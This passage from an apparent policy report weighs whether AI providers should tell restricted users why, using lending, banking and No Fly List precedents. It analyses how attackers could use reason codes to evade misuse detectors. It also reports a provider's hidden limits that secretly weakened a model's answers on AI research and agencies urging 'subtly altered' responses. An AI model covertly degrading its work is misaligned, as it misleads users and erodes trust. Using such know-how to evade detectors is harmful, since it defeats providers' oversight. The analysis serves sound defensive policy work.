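Disclosure therefore tends to hurt a lender that didn't expect applicants to respond to its rule, especially if the factors are easy to change and don't affect repayment. It tends to help if the lender has already allowed for gaming, or if most of the people who respond are creditworthy applicants who were narrowly rejected. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) finds that a lender may do best by revealing all or only part of its rule.

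US denial notices reveal part of the scoring rule, since the lender names the factor but can keep the weights and the pass mark secret. The last row shows the risk of this compromise. An applicant who knows what to change but not by how much may go to the trouble of making a change that falls just short.

Lenders can also choose rules that make improvement easier than gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, use the example of a teacher who grades a test and homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to only one. If the two count equally, study raises the final grade by 2 points and cheating by 1.5. If the test counts for 80%, cheating on it raises the grade by 2.4, so a student who cares only about the grade will cheat. But if study added just 1 point to each, no reasonable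 grading scheme would reward it, because a student could spend half the hour cheating on each and gain 1.5 points on both. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that good incentives are impossible exactly when this kind of substitution is available.

A lender that checks credit utilisation on a single date similarly rewards borrowers who time their payments to that date. If it also looked at average balances over two years, borrowers would have to pay down debt to improve both figures.

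These models usually assume that people understand the rule and calculate their best response. In the model and user studies of *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024), people instead respond to the weights they think the rule uses. Few of the student borrowers who were emailed about their FICO score seem to have looked at it. Most people who receive a denial notice are probably less calculating than these models assume.

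### Who gains and who pays

Gaming isn't always bad. Bambauer and Zarsky count it as a gain in autonomy, because it gives people some control over how others judge them. But they say it also wastes both sides' effort on moves and countermoves, and usually makes decisions less accurate. People who don't game also end up subsidising those who do.

They decline to rank these values, but their examples suggest that gaming does the most damage when it makes a rule worse than the alternatives, or when the people best able to game the rule are those it was meant to catch. US police looking for drug couriers on highways were once told to watch for a single key on the keyring, fast-food bags and air fresheners. A large drug ring can learn the list and have its drivers avoid these signs. Innocent drivers have no reason to know about the list, so over time they make up a larger share of the people the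 police stop.

In ordinary lending, the people who are best at gaming the score are more likely to be educated or well off. Giving reasons to every rejected applicant could make lending fairer, because it spreads knowledge that insiders already have. But if a lender counters gaming by switching to factors that are hard to change, such as postcode or occupation, it may unfairly penalise people in poor areas or badly paid jobs.

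### How flagged AI users differ from borrowers

Most people who are refused a loan want to qualify honestly, and many can become safer borrowers. But a wrongly flagged AI user has nothing to improve. A security researcher who rewords a legitimate request to avoid another false flag is gaming under Bambauer and Zarsky's definition, because the purpose of the request stays the same. Yet the rewording leads to a more accurate decision, and OpenAI's help page gives this kind of advice.

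Other flagged users are hostile, and for them the money or effort a change takes matters most. Renting a place on a credit card account costs over $1,000, while rewording a request takes seconds, and an attacker can try many versions. Raising the threshold works for a lender only because gaming the score takes a lot of money or effort. If it takes almost none, a stricter rule mainly burdens honest people. Some features are still hard for an attacker to give up. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam and noted that a spammer can't remove a link to malware without defeating the point of the message.

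A borrower also normally has one credit file, which follows them from lender to lender, but a person whom an AI provider bans can often open another account that may carry no record of the old one. Lenders can see which borrowers default and change their scoring when a factor stops predicting default, whereas an AI provider rarely finds out what a user it failed to flag went on to do.

Evidence from credit applies best to people in trusted access schemes. The provider has verified their identity, so, like borrowers, they can't easily start again under another name if they lose access for misuse.

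## What does an attacker learn from an explained denial?

Attackers learn a good deal from a restriction even if the provider never explains it. They know what they asked for, when, and on which account, and they can usually see whether the answer arrived. How much more they learn from a reason depends on what it contains. Naming the policy they broke helps them little, but revealing the detector's threshold could help them a lot.

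### What a reason adds to a block

Someone who asks a model to help steal passwords and gets an error within seconds can guess which policy applies, and the speed suggests that software made the decision. If they have several accounts, they can also compare how the provider treats each one.

A reason could add five kinds of detail, which the table ranks from least to most useful to an attacker. The examples are invented.

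| Detail | Example | What an attacker gains | What a wrongly flagged user gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy category | "Cybersecurity" | Almost nothing | The general subject |
| Time window | "Activity from 3 to 9 March" | A rough idea of which activity the detector noticed, and how fast | A way to connect the flag to a project, or to someone else using the account |
| Offending item | "Your request of 5 March to scan 4,000 addresses" | A way to separate what the detector caught from what it missed | Usually the most important fact for an appeal |
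| Type of signal | "Payment details shared with banned accounts" | Knowledge of what the provider can see besides the text | An explanation for something like a shared company card |
| Threshold | "Risk score 83, limit 80" | How much they need to change | Very little |

Which details of an explanation help most depends partly on the attacker. Someone running one account learns little from being told which request led to the restriction, because they already know which of their requests were malicious. An operator who hides misuse among thousands of ordinary requests would learn which requests stood out.

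The threshold is the most dangerous detail to reveal and one of the least useful to an innocent user, so a provider loses little by keeping it secret. US lenders can also keep their passing scores secret. It is harder to decide whether to reveal the offending item and the type of signal, because innocent users often need these details and attackers can use them.

OpenAI already treats some of these details differently in Daybreak, its trusted access scheme for cybersecurity. It notifies people who lose access because their security settings or paid plan no longer qualify, telling them what the problem is and where to fix it. It won't describe the identity checks to people who fail them. An honest applicant who learns that a security key is missing can buy one, but someone with forged documents would benefit from knowing which check caught them.

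### Counting the information

Information theory measures what a message reveals in bits. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If a message can take several values, and value *i* has probability *p*(*i*), the average number of bits it carries is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*i*) log₂ *p*(*i*)

An allow-or-block result gives an attacker at most one bit of information. Someone who is already 99% sure that the provider will block a request learns only 0.08 bits on average from the result.

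Suppose the provider attaches one of eight reason codes to each block. If all eight are equally common, a code adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits to what the attacker learns from the block, which is the maximum. If one code covers 90% of blocks and the other seven share the rest evenly, the average falls to 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂ 70 ≈ 0.75 bits. Anthropic's API has five refusal categories plus an empty field for other cases, so its codes can add at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. In practice they must add less, because a person who asks for malware can predict the category.

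Reason codes may be more harmful than these numbers suggest, because bits measure how surprising a message is, not how useful it is. A code that distinguishes cybersecurity from biology can carry one bit, and so can a code that distinguishes accounts just over the threshold from accounts far over it. The first code tells attackers little, since they already know which subject they asked about. But if the second code tells them they are barely over the threshold, they know that a small change might be enough to get under it.

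The average also understates how much a rare code reveals. If a provider uses a code for 1% of restrictions, perhaps for accounts linked to a banned network, that code adds only 0.07 bits to the average, but the operator who receives it gets about 6.6 bits of information on the subject the provider most wants to protect.

Providers can reveal less to attackers by delaying restrictions. If a provider restricts accounts in weekly batches, a user who sent 500 requests that week can't tell which one caused the restriction. Identifying one request out of 500 takes about nine bits of information, and a policy category provides few of those. But attackers can keep working until the end of the week. Delaying only the explanation hides much less, since the attacker still sees the block as it happens.

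Providers can also group several signals under one code. Merging eight codes into two lowers the most an attacker can learn from the code in each denial from three bits to one, but it also makes the explanation vaguer, a fault the CFPB criticised in lenders' notices.

An attacker with many accounts can learn more from explained denials. Suppose each notice has a 1% chance of containing something useful. A person with one account will probably learn nothing, but an operator with 300 accounts has a 95% chance of receiving at least one useful notice, and can apply the lesson to every account. This assumes that the notices differ. Three hundred copies of the same policy category are no more useful than one, so for a provider worried about large networks, details specific to each account are a greater risk than standard codes.

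### A break-even calculation

Whether the leak is worth accepting depends on how many innocent users the reasons help. The figures in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a provider restricts 10,000 accounts, 500 of them wrongly. Without reasons, 20% of the innocent users get their access back. With reasons, 50% do, because they know what to dispute, so 150 more innocent users regain access. But 1% of the 9,500 real offenders, 95 people, use what they learn from the reasons to evade the detector. In this example, giving reasons does more good than harm if one extra evader does less than about 1.6 times (150 / 95) as much harm as one wrongful lockout.

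More generally, let *w* be the share of restrictions that are wrong, *g* the increase in the share of innocent users restored, and *e* the share of offenders who evade because of the reason. If *E* is the harm done by one extra evader and *L* the harm of one wrongful lockout, reasons pay when

*E* / *L* < *w·g* / ((1 − *w*)·*e*)

| Wrong restrictions | Offenders who evade because of the reason | Break-even ratio |
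|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.3 |
| 37% | 1% | 17.5 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 15.8 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.3 |

The 37% row uses the share of legitimate users left after human review in the earlier example of a provider with one million accounts. The case for giving reasons is stronger when the detector is less accurate.

A single break-even ratio for a whole explanation can also hide large differences between its parts. Suppose that naming the policy category and the offending item raises the share of innocent users restored from 20% to 40% and helps 0.1% of offenders evade. That restores 100 more people and adds 9.5 evaders, a break-even ratio of 10.5. Adding the type of signal then raises the share restored from 40% to 50% but helps another 0.9% of offenders evade. That restores 50 more people and adds 85.5 evaders, a ratio of about 0.6. The combined ratio is still 1.6, but in this case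 the provider should probably name the category and the item and withhold the type of signal.

The calculation leaves out some effects. Giving a reason might persuade some offenders to stop, or help others write a more convincing appeal. Each successful appeal by an innocent user gives the provider a labelled mistake to train its detector on, which should help people who never appealed.

### Spam, fraud, cyberattacks and biology

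If a wrongful lockout costs the user $500 in lost work, then in the 5% example giving reasons is worthwhile as long as each extra evader does less than about $790 of harm. A spammer who lasts a few more days might cause $50 of nuisance, so giving reasons is easy to justify unless one spammer controls thousands of accounts and applies the lesson to all of them.

Giving reasons is harder to justify in fraud cases. If each extra evader takes $5,000 from a victim, explanations are worthwhile only if fewer than about 0.16% of offenders evade because of them. A fraud team may reasonably doubt that it can keep the share that low if it discloses signals such as shared payment details.

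In cybersecurity, the detector is more likely to flag honest users, because defenders and attackers send similar requests. If half the restricted accounts belong to honest users, the break-even ratio rises to 30, or $15,000 of harm per evader. If one evader in 100 did $1 million of damage, the average harm would be $10,000 per evader, so giving reasons would still be worthwhile. Stronger models could weaken the case for giving reasons by making each evader more dangerous, and a more accurate detector would weaken it by wrongly restricting fewer people.

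Biological misuse is different because the worst outcome is so bad. If one evader in a million contributed to an attack that cost $1 trillion, the average harm would be $1 million per evader. Restoring 150 people is worth $75,000 at $500 each, so the benefit would outweigh the harm only if the expected number of extra evaders stayed below 0.075. That is a good argument for keeping biology signals and thresholds secret. It is a much weaker argument against naming the policy category, which would hardly help anyone evade, because someone who asks how to make a pathogen spread more easily already knows what the request is about.

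### The case for silence

Providers have argued most fully for secrecy in the case of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) calls distillation adversarial when it is systematic and unauthorised.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the fullest public description of the problem. In February, the company accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax. According to Just Security, an online journal on law and security policy, OpenAI and Google also disclosed extraction attempts that month. In September, US agencies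 accused six Chinese companies of similar campaigns. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as lacking any factual or legal basis and described distillation as a neutral, widely used technique.

Restrictions for suspected distillation are hard to explain because a single request usually looks innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. An innocent user would therefore learn almost nothing from the policy category, and seeing the flagged prompt would only puzzle them. The true reason is a connection to other accounts, and explaining it means revealing the type of signal used to detect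 distillation.

An explained denial is more useful to an attacker who runs many accounts, because a detail sent to one account could help with all of them. Commercial resellers run large numbers of accounts and pass the access on to their customers. Anthropic found one that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

Providers also describe distillation as a safety problem, so each evader could do more harm. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, OpenAI argues for a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. A developer who copies a model's abilities doesn't have to copy its safeguards, so the harm could extend to everyone who uses the copy.

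In a joint advisory on the Chinese campaigns, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) go further and urge AI companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. A distiller may train on slightly worse answers for weeks, whereas one who gets a refusal can move to another account at once.

Anthropic hid its limits on AI research in Claude Fable 5 for a similar reason, since people can probe safeguards they can see. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that in June the company abandoned the hidden limits and promised to give developers a reason for each refusal through the API.

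### Do explanations speed up evasion?

The case for secrecy depends on explanations helping attackers adapt faster, but the distillation campaigns show that the most capable attackers adapt quickly without them. According to Anthropic, when it bans an account in one of these networks, a new one replaces it. MiniMax also redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. That wasn't a response to a ban, but it shows how fast such an operation can change course.

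NSA, CISA and FBI report that the companies they accuse switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, and that they test the quality of the answers they collect to detect countermeasures. Restricted users may therefore discover a restriction that the provider doesn't tell them about. Silence probably still delays detection, since a refusal is obvious immediately, while a small drop in quality shows up only across many answers.

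These are well-funded organisations, but a lone scammer with one account may depend much more on the wording of a notice. Evidence about ordinary offenders is mixed. The silent filters in the Nextdoor trials kept working because the people they affected didn't adapt, so silent filtering suits a provider that mainly wants to contain the harm. On Reddit, removals fell after explanations, which could reflect either better behaviour or better evasion. Neither project compared explained and unexplained restrictions on spammers or fraudsters. Credit fraudsters seem to learn their methods from intermediaries rather than from lenders' letters.

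A large provider could settle much of this by randomly assigning restricted accounts to receive either a category code or a more specific reason, then counting how many of the same people it caught again on new accounts. If it normally caught 10% again and the specific reason raised that to 11%, about 15,000 accounts in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. A large provider should have enough accounts for this. OpenAI bans between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week in coordinated networks, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 on the company's November post.

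The design has two weaknesses. The provider can't count people it fails to catch. Members of a network could also share their notices, so the provider would have to assign whole networks to one group or the other, which would mean restricting more accounts before it had a clear answer.

### Making attempts expensive

Providers have defences against probing besides secrecy. Anthropic's API already labels some refused requests as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, the record of intermediate steps that distillers most want. Yet Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The company uses several defences together, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, but it does show that a provider can name the category and still greatly reduce harvesting.

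Part of the approach is to make repeated attempts harder and more expensive. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning get tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its safeguards refuse, provided the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1%. In models of strategic classification, people game a rule less when each change is harder or more expensive to make, and the same should apply to probing a detector.

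The detector will wrongly refuse some honest developers' requests. If it refuses 0.1% of harmless requests, a developer who sends 100,000 of them would get about 100 wrong refusals. But the developer can see and count these refusals, and complain about them.

Providers can also rely on speed instead of secrecy. 许 reports that Anthropic closed some distillation accounts less than two hours after their attacks began. Quick bans give the operator a clear idea of what triggered them, unlike the weekly batches described above, but they leave little time to collect data. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic (tokens are the small pieces of text in which AI companies measure usage).

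### What silence costs honest users

Among attackers, organised groups that test for silent restrictions are best able to discover them. Most honest users have no reason to check. A small company that buys access through a reseller might share the reseller's accounts with a distillation campaign and get subtly worse answers for months. It would probably blame its own software or the model.

Silence also affects people the provider never restricted. Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research affected very little of its traffic, but users who know that a provider sometimes secretly weakens its answers can suspect it whenever an answer is poor. Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, who called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Earlier in the year, developers had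 complained that quiet changes to Claude Code had made it worse.

The provider also loses information. It can estimate its error rate reasonably well by auditing a random sample of its restrictions. If 5% of 10,000 restrictions are wrong, an audit of 400 should find about 20 mistakes and put the true rate at roughly 3 to 7%. But the other 480 or so innocent users would remain restricted. Auditors also see only what is in the logs, where an authorised test of a client's network may look exactly like a break-in. The client's written permission would settle the question, but the user can't send it if they don't know that anything is wrong.

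Users are more likely to notice a ban than a weakened answer, but a ban can also come without an explanation. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a report by another Chinese technology outlet, 机器之心, describes social media posts from 8 November 2026 in which people said their OpenAI accounts had vanished without even an email. Many of the cases seemed to involve resold or shared access, but some people said they had only used the free version to read academic papers. The posts are unconfirmed, and OpenAI had not commented when the article appeared. Anyone who really received no email would have had to find OpenAI's separate appeal form.

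The same article describes a security researcher whom OpenAI had banned earlier for "Cyber Abuse" after work on reverse engineering (studying a finished program to find out how it works). After 11 days, OpenAI restored the account, apologised and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering. The label gave the researcher a policy area to dispute, and an attacker could have learned almost nothing from it.

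## Which fields withhold reasons, and what do they offer instead?

Banks withhold reasons from customers they suspect of crime, and US agencies withhold them from suspected terrorists they keep off aircraft, because a guilty person could use an explanation to escape an investigation. Both can wrongly restrict innocent people. Courts and regulators have pushed the banks and agencies to tell people more, but have accepted several substitutes for a full explanation where giving one would be dangerous.

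### Suspicious activity reports

US banks must report suspected criminal transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. The Bank Secrecy Act bars them from telling the customer concerned about the report or disclosing anything that would show it exists. Britain has a similar ban on "tipping off". FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators in September, justifies the secrecy on the grounds that a leak could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file reports.

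A bank customer can't correct a mistaken report without knowing about it. They also can't sue the bank over it, because the law quoted in FinCEN's *Bank Secrecy Act Suspicious Activity Report (BSA-SAR)* protects banks from liability both for filing a report and for not telling the customer.

But the ban is narrower than many customers' experience suggests. It doesn't cover "the underlying facts, transactions, and documents" behind a report. A bank can tell a customer that it is closing an account over suspected fraud and discuss the dates, amounts and parties of the transactions that worried it. It can do this even if a well-informed customer could guess from those facts that the bank has filed a report.

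The regulators issued the statement because respondents to a 2025 consultation on payment fraud had asked what bank staff could safely tell customers. *Talk to Your Customers* (2026), a legal commentary from Subject to Inquiry, concludes that banks can probably disclose more than some had thought. Banks have reason to be cautious, because revealing a report breaks federal law and usually no rule requires them to explain why they closed a current account.

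Suppose a bank closes a shop's account because the shopkeeper deposited a cheque that a customer had forged. If the bank names the cheque, the shopkeeper can send the invoice and the customer's details. Otherwise, the shopkeeper may assume that the problem was an overdraft and never mention the cheque. The September statement allows the bank to name the cheque but doesn't require it to. Pratt (2026) argues in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that regulators should have made explanations mandatory.

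Under Regulation B, a lender that closes a credit card account over suspected fraud generally has to give reasons. The joint statement doesn't mention that regulation, but it distinguishes between a report to the government and the facts behind it, which seems to remove most of the conflict between giving reasons and keeping the report confidential. The lender can write that it closed the account because another bank's customer reported two payments as unauthorised, and leave out whether it told the government.

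Giving reasons is harder if the lender's policy is to close any account after a second suspicious activity report. The lender could then describe the transactions behind the reports, which would tell the customer what to dispute, but it could not describe the policy that led it to close the account.

Similarly, an AI provider that has referred a user to the police may have good reason to keep the referral secret, but it could still tell the user which requests led to the ban.

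### Britain's rules on closing accounts

Since 28 April 2026, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to explain many account closures (Regulation Tomorrow, *New termination provisions for PSR contracts*, 2026). Under HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), the explanation must be "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand why the account is being closed. The firm must also tell the customer how to complain to it and mention any right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

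| Situation | Minimum notice | Specific reasons required? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary closure, contract made since 28 April 2026 | 90 days | Yes |
| Ordinary closure, older contract | Two months | No |
| Customer abused staff or gave false information to get the account | None, but the firm must write without delay | Yes |
| Firm reasonably suspects use in serious crime, or can't complete its legally required customer checks | None | No |

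The rules cover open-ended contracts, but the duty to give reasons doesn't apply to most existing accounts because they predate it. Where the duty conflicts with another law, such as the ban on tipping off, the other law prevails.

The last row matters most for people under mistaken suspicion. A customer whose bank drops them for commercial reasons gets 90 days' warning and a specific explanation, but one whom the bank wrongly suspects of serious crime may get neither. The serious-crime exception removes the whole notice, including the part about how to complain. It is reasonable to let a bank stop a money launderer immediately, but the bank could often still tell the customer where to complain. Under the regulations, customers who abuse staff lose the 90 days but still get an explanation.

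An AI provider also needs to act quickly against malware, so a 90-day wait would make little sense. It could instead restrict the account at once and send the reasons without delay, as in the third row.

### Debanking in the United States

In the United States, the debate has been over whether banks closed accounts for political reasons, a practice critics call debanking. Greenberg Traurig's *Federal and State Efforts Intensify Focus on Debanking* describes President Trump's executive order of 7 August 2025, which declared that nobody should lose access to financial services because of their beliefs, affiliations or political views.

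Regulators then stopped considering "reputation risk" when supervising banks, meaning the idea that a customer could harm a bank by attracting bad publicity. A final rule announced by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, also bars regulators from pressing banks to close accounts because of customers' views or lawful but politically disfavoured business. The rule took effect on 9 June, according to The Show-Me Banker's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026). It doesn't entitle customers to an explanation from their bank.

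The OCC also investigated the nine largest national banks it supervises. *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) describes the results, published in October. The agency reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and received about 420,000 pages of documents. It found that between 2020 and September 2025, all nine banks had policies that may have led them to deny or limit services because of customers' beliefs or lawful business. Affected industries included coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets.

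*OCC says nine largest US banks engaged in debanking practices* (Mullick, 2026) gives two examples from the report. A bank-owned payment processor closed the account of a merchant selling pro-Trump merchandise, and a bank refused to serve a public education organisation because of its partisan ties. The OCC announced no fines. The banks have previously attributed such restrictions to regulatory pressure, risk management and concerns about financial crime.

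The head of the OCC called the evidence "irrefutable", which is stronger than a finding that policies may have led to refusals. The review began with a presidential order about political bias, so it was not a neutral survey of why banks close accounts. But the banks' defence is hard to check because they habitually give customers no reasons, so a customer dropped over politics gets much the same letter as one suspected of fraud.

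Published figures don't show how many closures are mistakes. The 100,000 complaints went to banks that the OCC regulates, and the agency's summary doesn't specify how many concerned closed accounts. *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026) reported in June that more than 20,000 consumers had abruptly lost their accounts in recent months. Experts believed banks were responding to the administration's immigration policies, which would make many of those closures unrelated to anything the customer had done.

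### The No Fly List

The No Fly List bars people from flights to, from, within or over the United States. The FBI's Terrorist Screening Center decides who goes on it, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) enforces it at airports. The Center needs only a "reasonable suspicion" that a person poses one of four kinds of terrorist threat, such as a threat to an aircraft. It doesn't need a charge or conviction.

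Before 2015, travellers refused boarding could complain to DHS TRIP, a programme run by the US Department of Homeland Security. The Terrorist Screening Center reviewed the complaint, and the traveller got a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the No Fly List. The traveller could then go to a federal appeals court, but the government showed its evidence only to the judges, and the traveller still didn't find out whether they were on the list.

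Thirteen US citizens challenged this system in *Latif v. Holder* (2014), and the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon accepted their accounts for the purposes of the ruling. Ayman Latif, a Marine Corps veteran, was in Egypt with his family in April 2010 when an airline refused to let him fly home. He missed the medical evaluations he needed to keep his disability benefits, which fell from $899 a month to nothing. Four months later, the government gave him a waiver for a single flight. Another veteran, Raymond Knaeble, lost a job offer because he couldn't fly home for a medical examination. He eventually got back from Colombia after a 12-day journey through Panama and Mexico.

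In June 2014 the court ruled that the redress process was "wholly ineffective" and violated the constitutional right to due process. Because the government needed so little evidence to list someone, the court thought simple factual errors with easy explanations could well go uncorrected. It ordered the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list and why, in enough detail for them to respond with relevant evidence.

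The court left the government to design the new process, but suggested that it could protect secrets by providing an unclassified summary of its reasons or by showing the classified ones to a lawyer with a security clearance. The government could still withhold everything in some cases, but only after considering each one individually, and a court had to be able to review that decision. In *Mohamed v. Holder*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia also found the old process constitutionally inadequate.

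In October 2014, the government told seven of the 13 plaintiffs that they were not on the list, according to *Kashem, et al. v. Barr, et al* by the ACLU, which represented them. The other six received summaries of the reasons for their listing. The seven may have been on the list earlier, so this doesn't prove that the government had made seven mistakes. But they had spent more than four years in court, partly to find out whether they were on the list, which the government could easily have told them.

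### What the new letters contain

Under the procedure adopted in 2015, a US traveller on the No Fly List who applies for redress first gets a letter confirming their status. If they ask for more information, a second letter identifies which of the four criteria for listing applies and may include an unclassified summary of the evidence. The traveller can respond, the Terrorist Screening Center makes a recommendation, and the head of the TSA decides. The final order gives reasons as far as security allows, and the traveller can challenge it in a federal appeals court.

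The Ninth Circuit's ruling on four of the original plaintiffs, *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), shows how much these summaries vary. One listed statements supporting terrorism that the plaintiff had allegedly made, lectures he had allegedly bought and distributed, and a July 2010 interview with the FBI. Two others described alleged weapons training in Somalia. The fourth was a single sentence stating that the government had "concerns about the nature and purpose" of the plaintiff's 2010 travel to Yemen. The court stressed that the allegations were unproven and that the plaintiffs disputed them.

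The court upheld the procedure in these cases but set a demanding rule for future ones. The government may withhold a reason only if the reason is classified, truly affects national security, and can't be shared even in a limited way, such as in a summary or with a cleared lawyer, without harming security. Judges should make the government explain what it withheld, why, and why a less drastic measure wouldn't work. The court also held that travellers should generally get the unclassified evidence itself, but excused the government for sending only summaries because it thought the evidence wouldn't have changed the outcome.

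The U.S. District Court (2019) recalled in a later case that the Virginia court had found the revised process not deficient on its face, but had left open whether it would be adequate for every individual. Papers, Please! (2019), a group that defends freedom of travel, argues that courts now check too little, because appeals judges see only the record the agency compiled and presume that its findings of fact are valid.

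### What a notice or summary can do

The US Constitution's due process guarantee binds the government, so an AI company would be adopting these safeguards voluntarily. The easiest is to tell people that they are restricted without telling them why. This ended the uncertainty for the seven plaintiffs who weren't on the No Fly List, but a person who is on it can do little with that fact alone. An AI provider could send such a notice automatically, and it would have spared Codex subscribers searching their logs. Providers would have most reason to resist sending one in distillation cases.

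A summary gives the person something to answer. In the Somalia cases, the Ninth Circuit thought the plaintiffs could respond because they knew the subject of the government's concerns. Even the sentence about Yemen included a place and a year, which is more detail than an organisation's members get from the phrase "unusual activity" when Anthropic puts its account on hold. But the Yemen sentence didn't indicate whether the problem was a meeting, a payment or a mistaken identity.

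There is little evidence that summaries help innocent people clear their names. All four plaintiffs contested the reasons in their letters, none submitted evidence, and all stayed on the list. Their cases are a poor test, since the government had just reviewed each one before writing the summary. The ACLU complains that the government withheld evidence in its clients' favour and refused to hold live hearings where they could have shown their credibility.

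Summaries should work better for AI services than for travel restrictions. A detailed letter to a traveller could expose an informant, whereas an AI provider's evidence consists largely of requests the user already knows about. The exceptions are signals from other accounts or from the detector itself, and for these the Ninth Circuit's rule would be worth copying. The provider would record in each case which detail it withheld and why a vaguer version wouldn't do, rather than deciding once that all such signals are secret.

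### Letting someone else see the evidence

Judges can read evidence that is withheld from the traveller. In *Kashem*, they examined the classified material and agreed that revealing more about the Yemen trip would have endangered secrets, including the names of cooperating witnesses. This review is a check on the agency, which has to defend its secrecy to someone outside it, but the judge hears only one side. The Oregon court quoted an earlier appeals court, which wrote of secret evidence that one would be "hard pressed to design a procedure more likely to result in erroneous deprivations".

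An AI company could give an outside reviewer access to its flags, logs and thresholds under a confidentiality agreement. To match even the limited check that judges provide, the reviewer would need the power to demand an explanation and to lift a restriction. The reviewer would still be less independent than a judge, because the company would choose and pay them.

A lawyer with a security clearance could see the secret evidence and argue the affected person's side. Both the Oregon court and the Ninth Circuit listed this option, but the *Kashem* plaintiffs never got to use it because the record didn't show that any of them had such a lawyer, so the case offers no evidence of how well it works. The Ninth Circuit also warned that the government might sometimes have good reason to keep material even from a cleared lawyer, and cited an earlier case in which disclosure to a few lawyers had led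 to leaks of military secrets.

Advocates for a private company's users wouldn't need government clearances. A security professional who signs a confidentiality agreement could look at a flagged account and recognise a routine penetration test, though they would have to question the user without hinting at what triggered the flag. Cost is the larger obstacle. If a provider banned 10,000 accounts a week, 5% of those users asked for an advocate and each case took two hours, the provider would need about 25 full-time advocates to cover the 1,000 hours of work a week. It could reasonably reserve them for organisations and for people whose livelihood depends on the account.

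Outside auditors look for errors across many decisions. The OCC's review took just over a year and uncovered policies that no single customer could have seen, but the agency didn't announce that any bank would reopen an account. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published a review of account access and closures in September 2023 and an update a year later, before the government tightened the rules. Audits can therefore help change policy, but they don't replace an appeal.

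AI companies could commission audits fairly easily, and auditors could test whether a detector disproportionately affects one profession or country without publishing how it works. But the OCC, as a regulator, has authority over the banks it reviewed, while an auditor hired by an AI company sees only what the company agrees to show. The terms of access would therefore matter as much as the auditor's skill.

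### Putting an end date on the restriction

A time limit reduces the harm of a mistake even if nobody discovers it, but the No Fly List has no time limit. By October 2019, the four *Kashem* plaintiffs had each been unable to fly for more than nine years, and none had ever faced criminal charges (ACLU 2019). Internal government policies require agencies to review citizens' listings periodically, but a listing continues unless somebody decides to end it. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that other restrictions based on reasonable suspicion, such as police stops, are temporary, but it accepted an indefinite restriction because of the danger of terrorism.

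Few AI restrictions could be justified that way, and providers already let some of them lapse. OpenAI, for example, refers to a seven-day period when it limits access to its stronger cyber models. Bans could work similarly, ending after six months unless a reviewer renewed them. This would usually add little risk, since a determined attacker can open another account within minutes, while an honest company that has built its software around one account has to wait for the ban to end. For suspected work on biological weapons, a provider could reasonably schedule a new human review instead of letting the ban lapse automatically.

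## Do appeals find the wrong decisions?

Appeals correct some wrongful bans, but outsiders can't tell how many go uncorrected. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts and reversed about 42,000 bans on appeal. Most banned users never appealed, and Anthropic publishes no check on whether their bans were right. OpenAI and Google disclose even less.

### Anthropic's figures

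Anthropic publishes its totals every six months on its Transparency Hub. The table starts with the figures in Anthropic (2025) and ends with those in Anthropic (2026). The last three columns are calculated from the others.

| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Bans appealed | Appeals won | Bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
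| Early 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| Late 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
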